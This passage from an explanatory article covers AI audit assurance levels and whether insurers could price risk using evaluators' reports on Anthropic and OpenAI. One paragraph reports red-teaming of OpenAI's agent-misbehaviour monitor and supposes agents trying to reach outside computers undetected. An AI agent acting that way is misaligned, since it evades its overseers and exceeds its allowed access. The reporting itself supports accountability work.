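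Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems at the lowest to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor at the highest. An audit report under this scheme would show how thorough the audit was, whereas the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company follows its own process.

That would make the results easier to use in a contract. A bank could require every AI supplier to have a current audit at the second level, and an insurer could tie a discount to the same level. A requirement for "outside evaluators" alone is of little use to either, because Anthropic's arrangement with METR and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would both satisfy it.

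AVERI hopes that buyers and insurers will help create demand for audits. The insurance blueprint by Trout and colleagues, whose authors include four people from AVERI, recommends that insurers consider which standards an auditor has checked a company against when deciding whether to cover it. It also recommends using existing audit reports to speed up the decision, and says reinsurers could encourage insurers to treat some standards as a minimum for cover.

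One author works at OpenAI and another at Anthropic, so people at both developers know about these ideas. Their authorship does not commit either company to anything, and the paper states that authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

Trout and colleagues admit that such a system is hard to start because its parts depend on each other. Insurers won't offer a discount for an audit that hardly anyone has, and without a discount a developer gains little commercially from being audited. Insurers broke a similar deadlock in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new hazards of electricity and paid for the testing themselves. In late 2026 the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI get their funding from other sources. METR, for example, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

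### What an underwriter could do with the reports

An underwriter deciding whether to insure the travel company would find almost nothing to use in METR's reports. The underwriter can't estimate how often one of Anthropic's models will invent a refund rule from knowing that the models are improving twice as fast as before. The reports might confirm the underwriter's suspicion that test results go out of date quickly.

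The reports are more relevant to an insurer that covers Anthropic itself. But even an insurer that fully accepted METR's conclusion that catastrophic risk was low would not know what premium to charge, because "low" could mean very different probabilities. The expected annual loss on a $300 million policy is $300,000 if "low" means a chance of one in 1,000 per year, and $3,000 if it means one in 100,000.

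Tests of a developer's monitoring come closer to what an insurer needs. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its own agents, and had found new weaknesses. To estimate the risk, an insurer would also have to know how often the agents misbehave and how much the monitor misses, which a list of weaknesses doesn't include. To use invented numbers, if agents tried to reach outside computers 40 times a year and the monitor missed 5% of the attempts, the insurer should expect two undetected attempts a year. If OpenAI repaired the monitor so that it missed only 1%, the figure would fall to 0.4.

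Timing is another difficulty. METR published its review of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, almost four months later, and by then it had already evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An insurer that used the review to price a one-year policy would mostly be covering models that METR had not reviewed.

A bank choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI would struggle to compare them, because METR measured the pace of research at Anthropic, while Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's tests. A careless buyer could also penalize the more open company, because a developer that admits no outside evaluators has no alarming report to explain. Common questions and pass marks would reduce that problem, but the evaluators have not agreed on any.

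Some of the published terms could still help an insurer ask better questions. Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and METR can disclose when redactions removed important evidence. An insurer covering either developer could ask the reason for each refusal or redaction and offer to read the full findings under a confidentiality agreement. Transluce will already have written an unredacted report for OpenAI's board committee, so sharing it would take the company very little work. The main obstacle would be getting OpenAI's consent, since an insurer offering a few hundred million dollars of cover has limited leverage.
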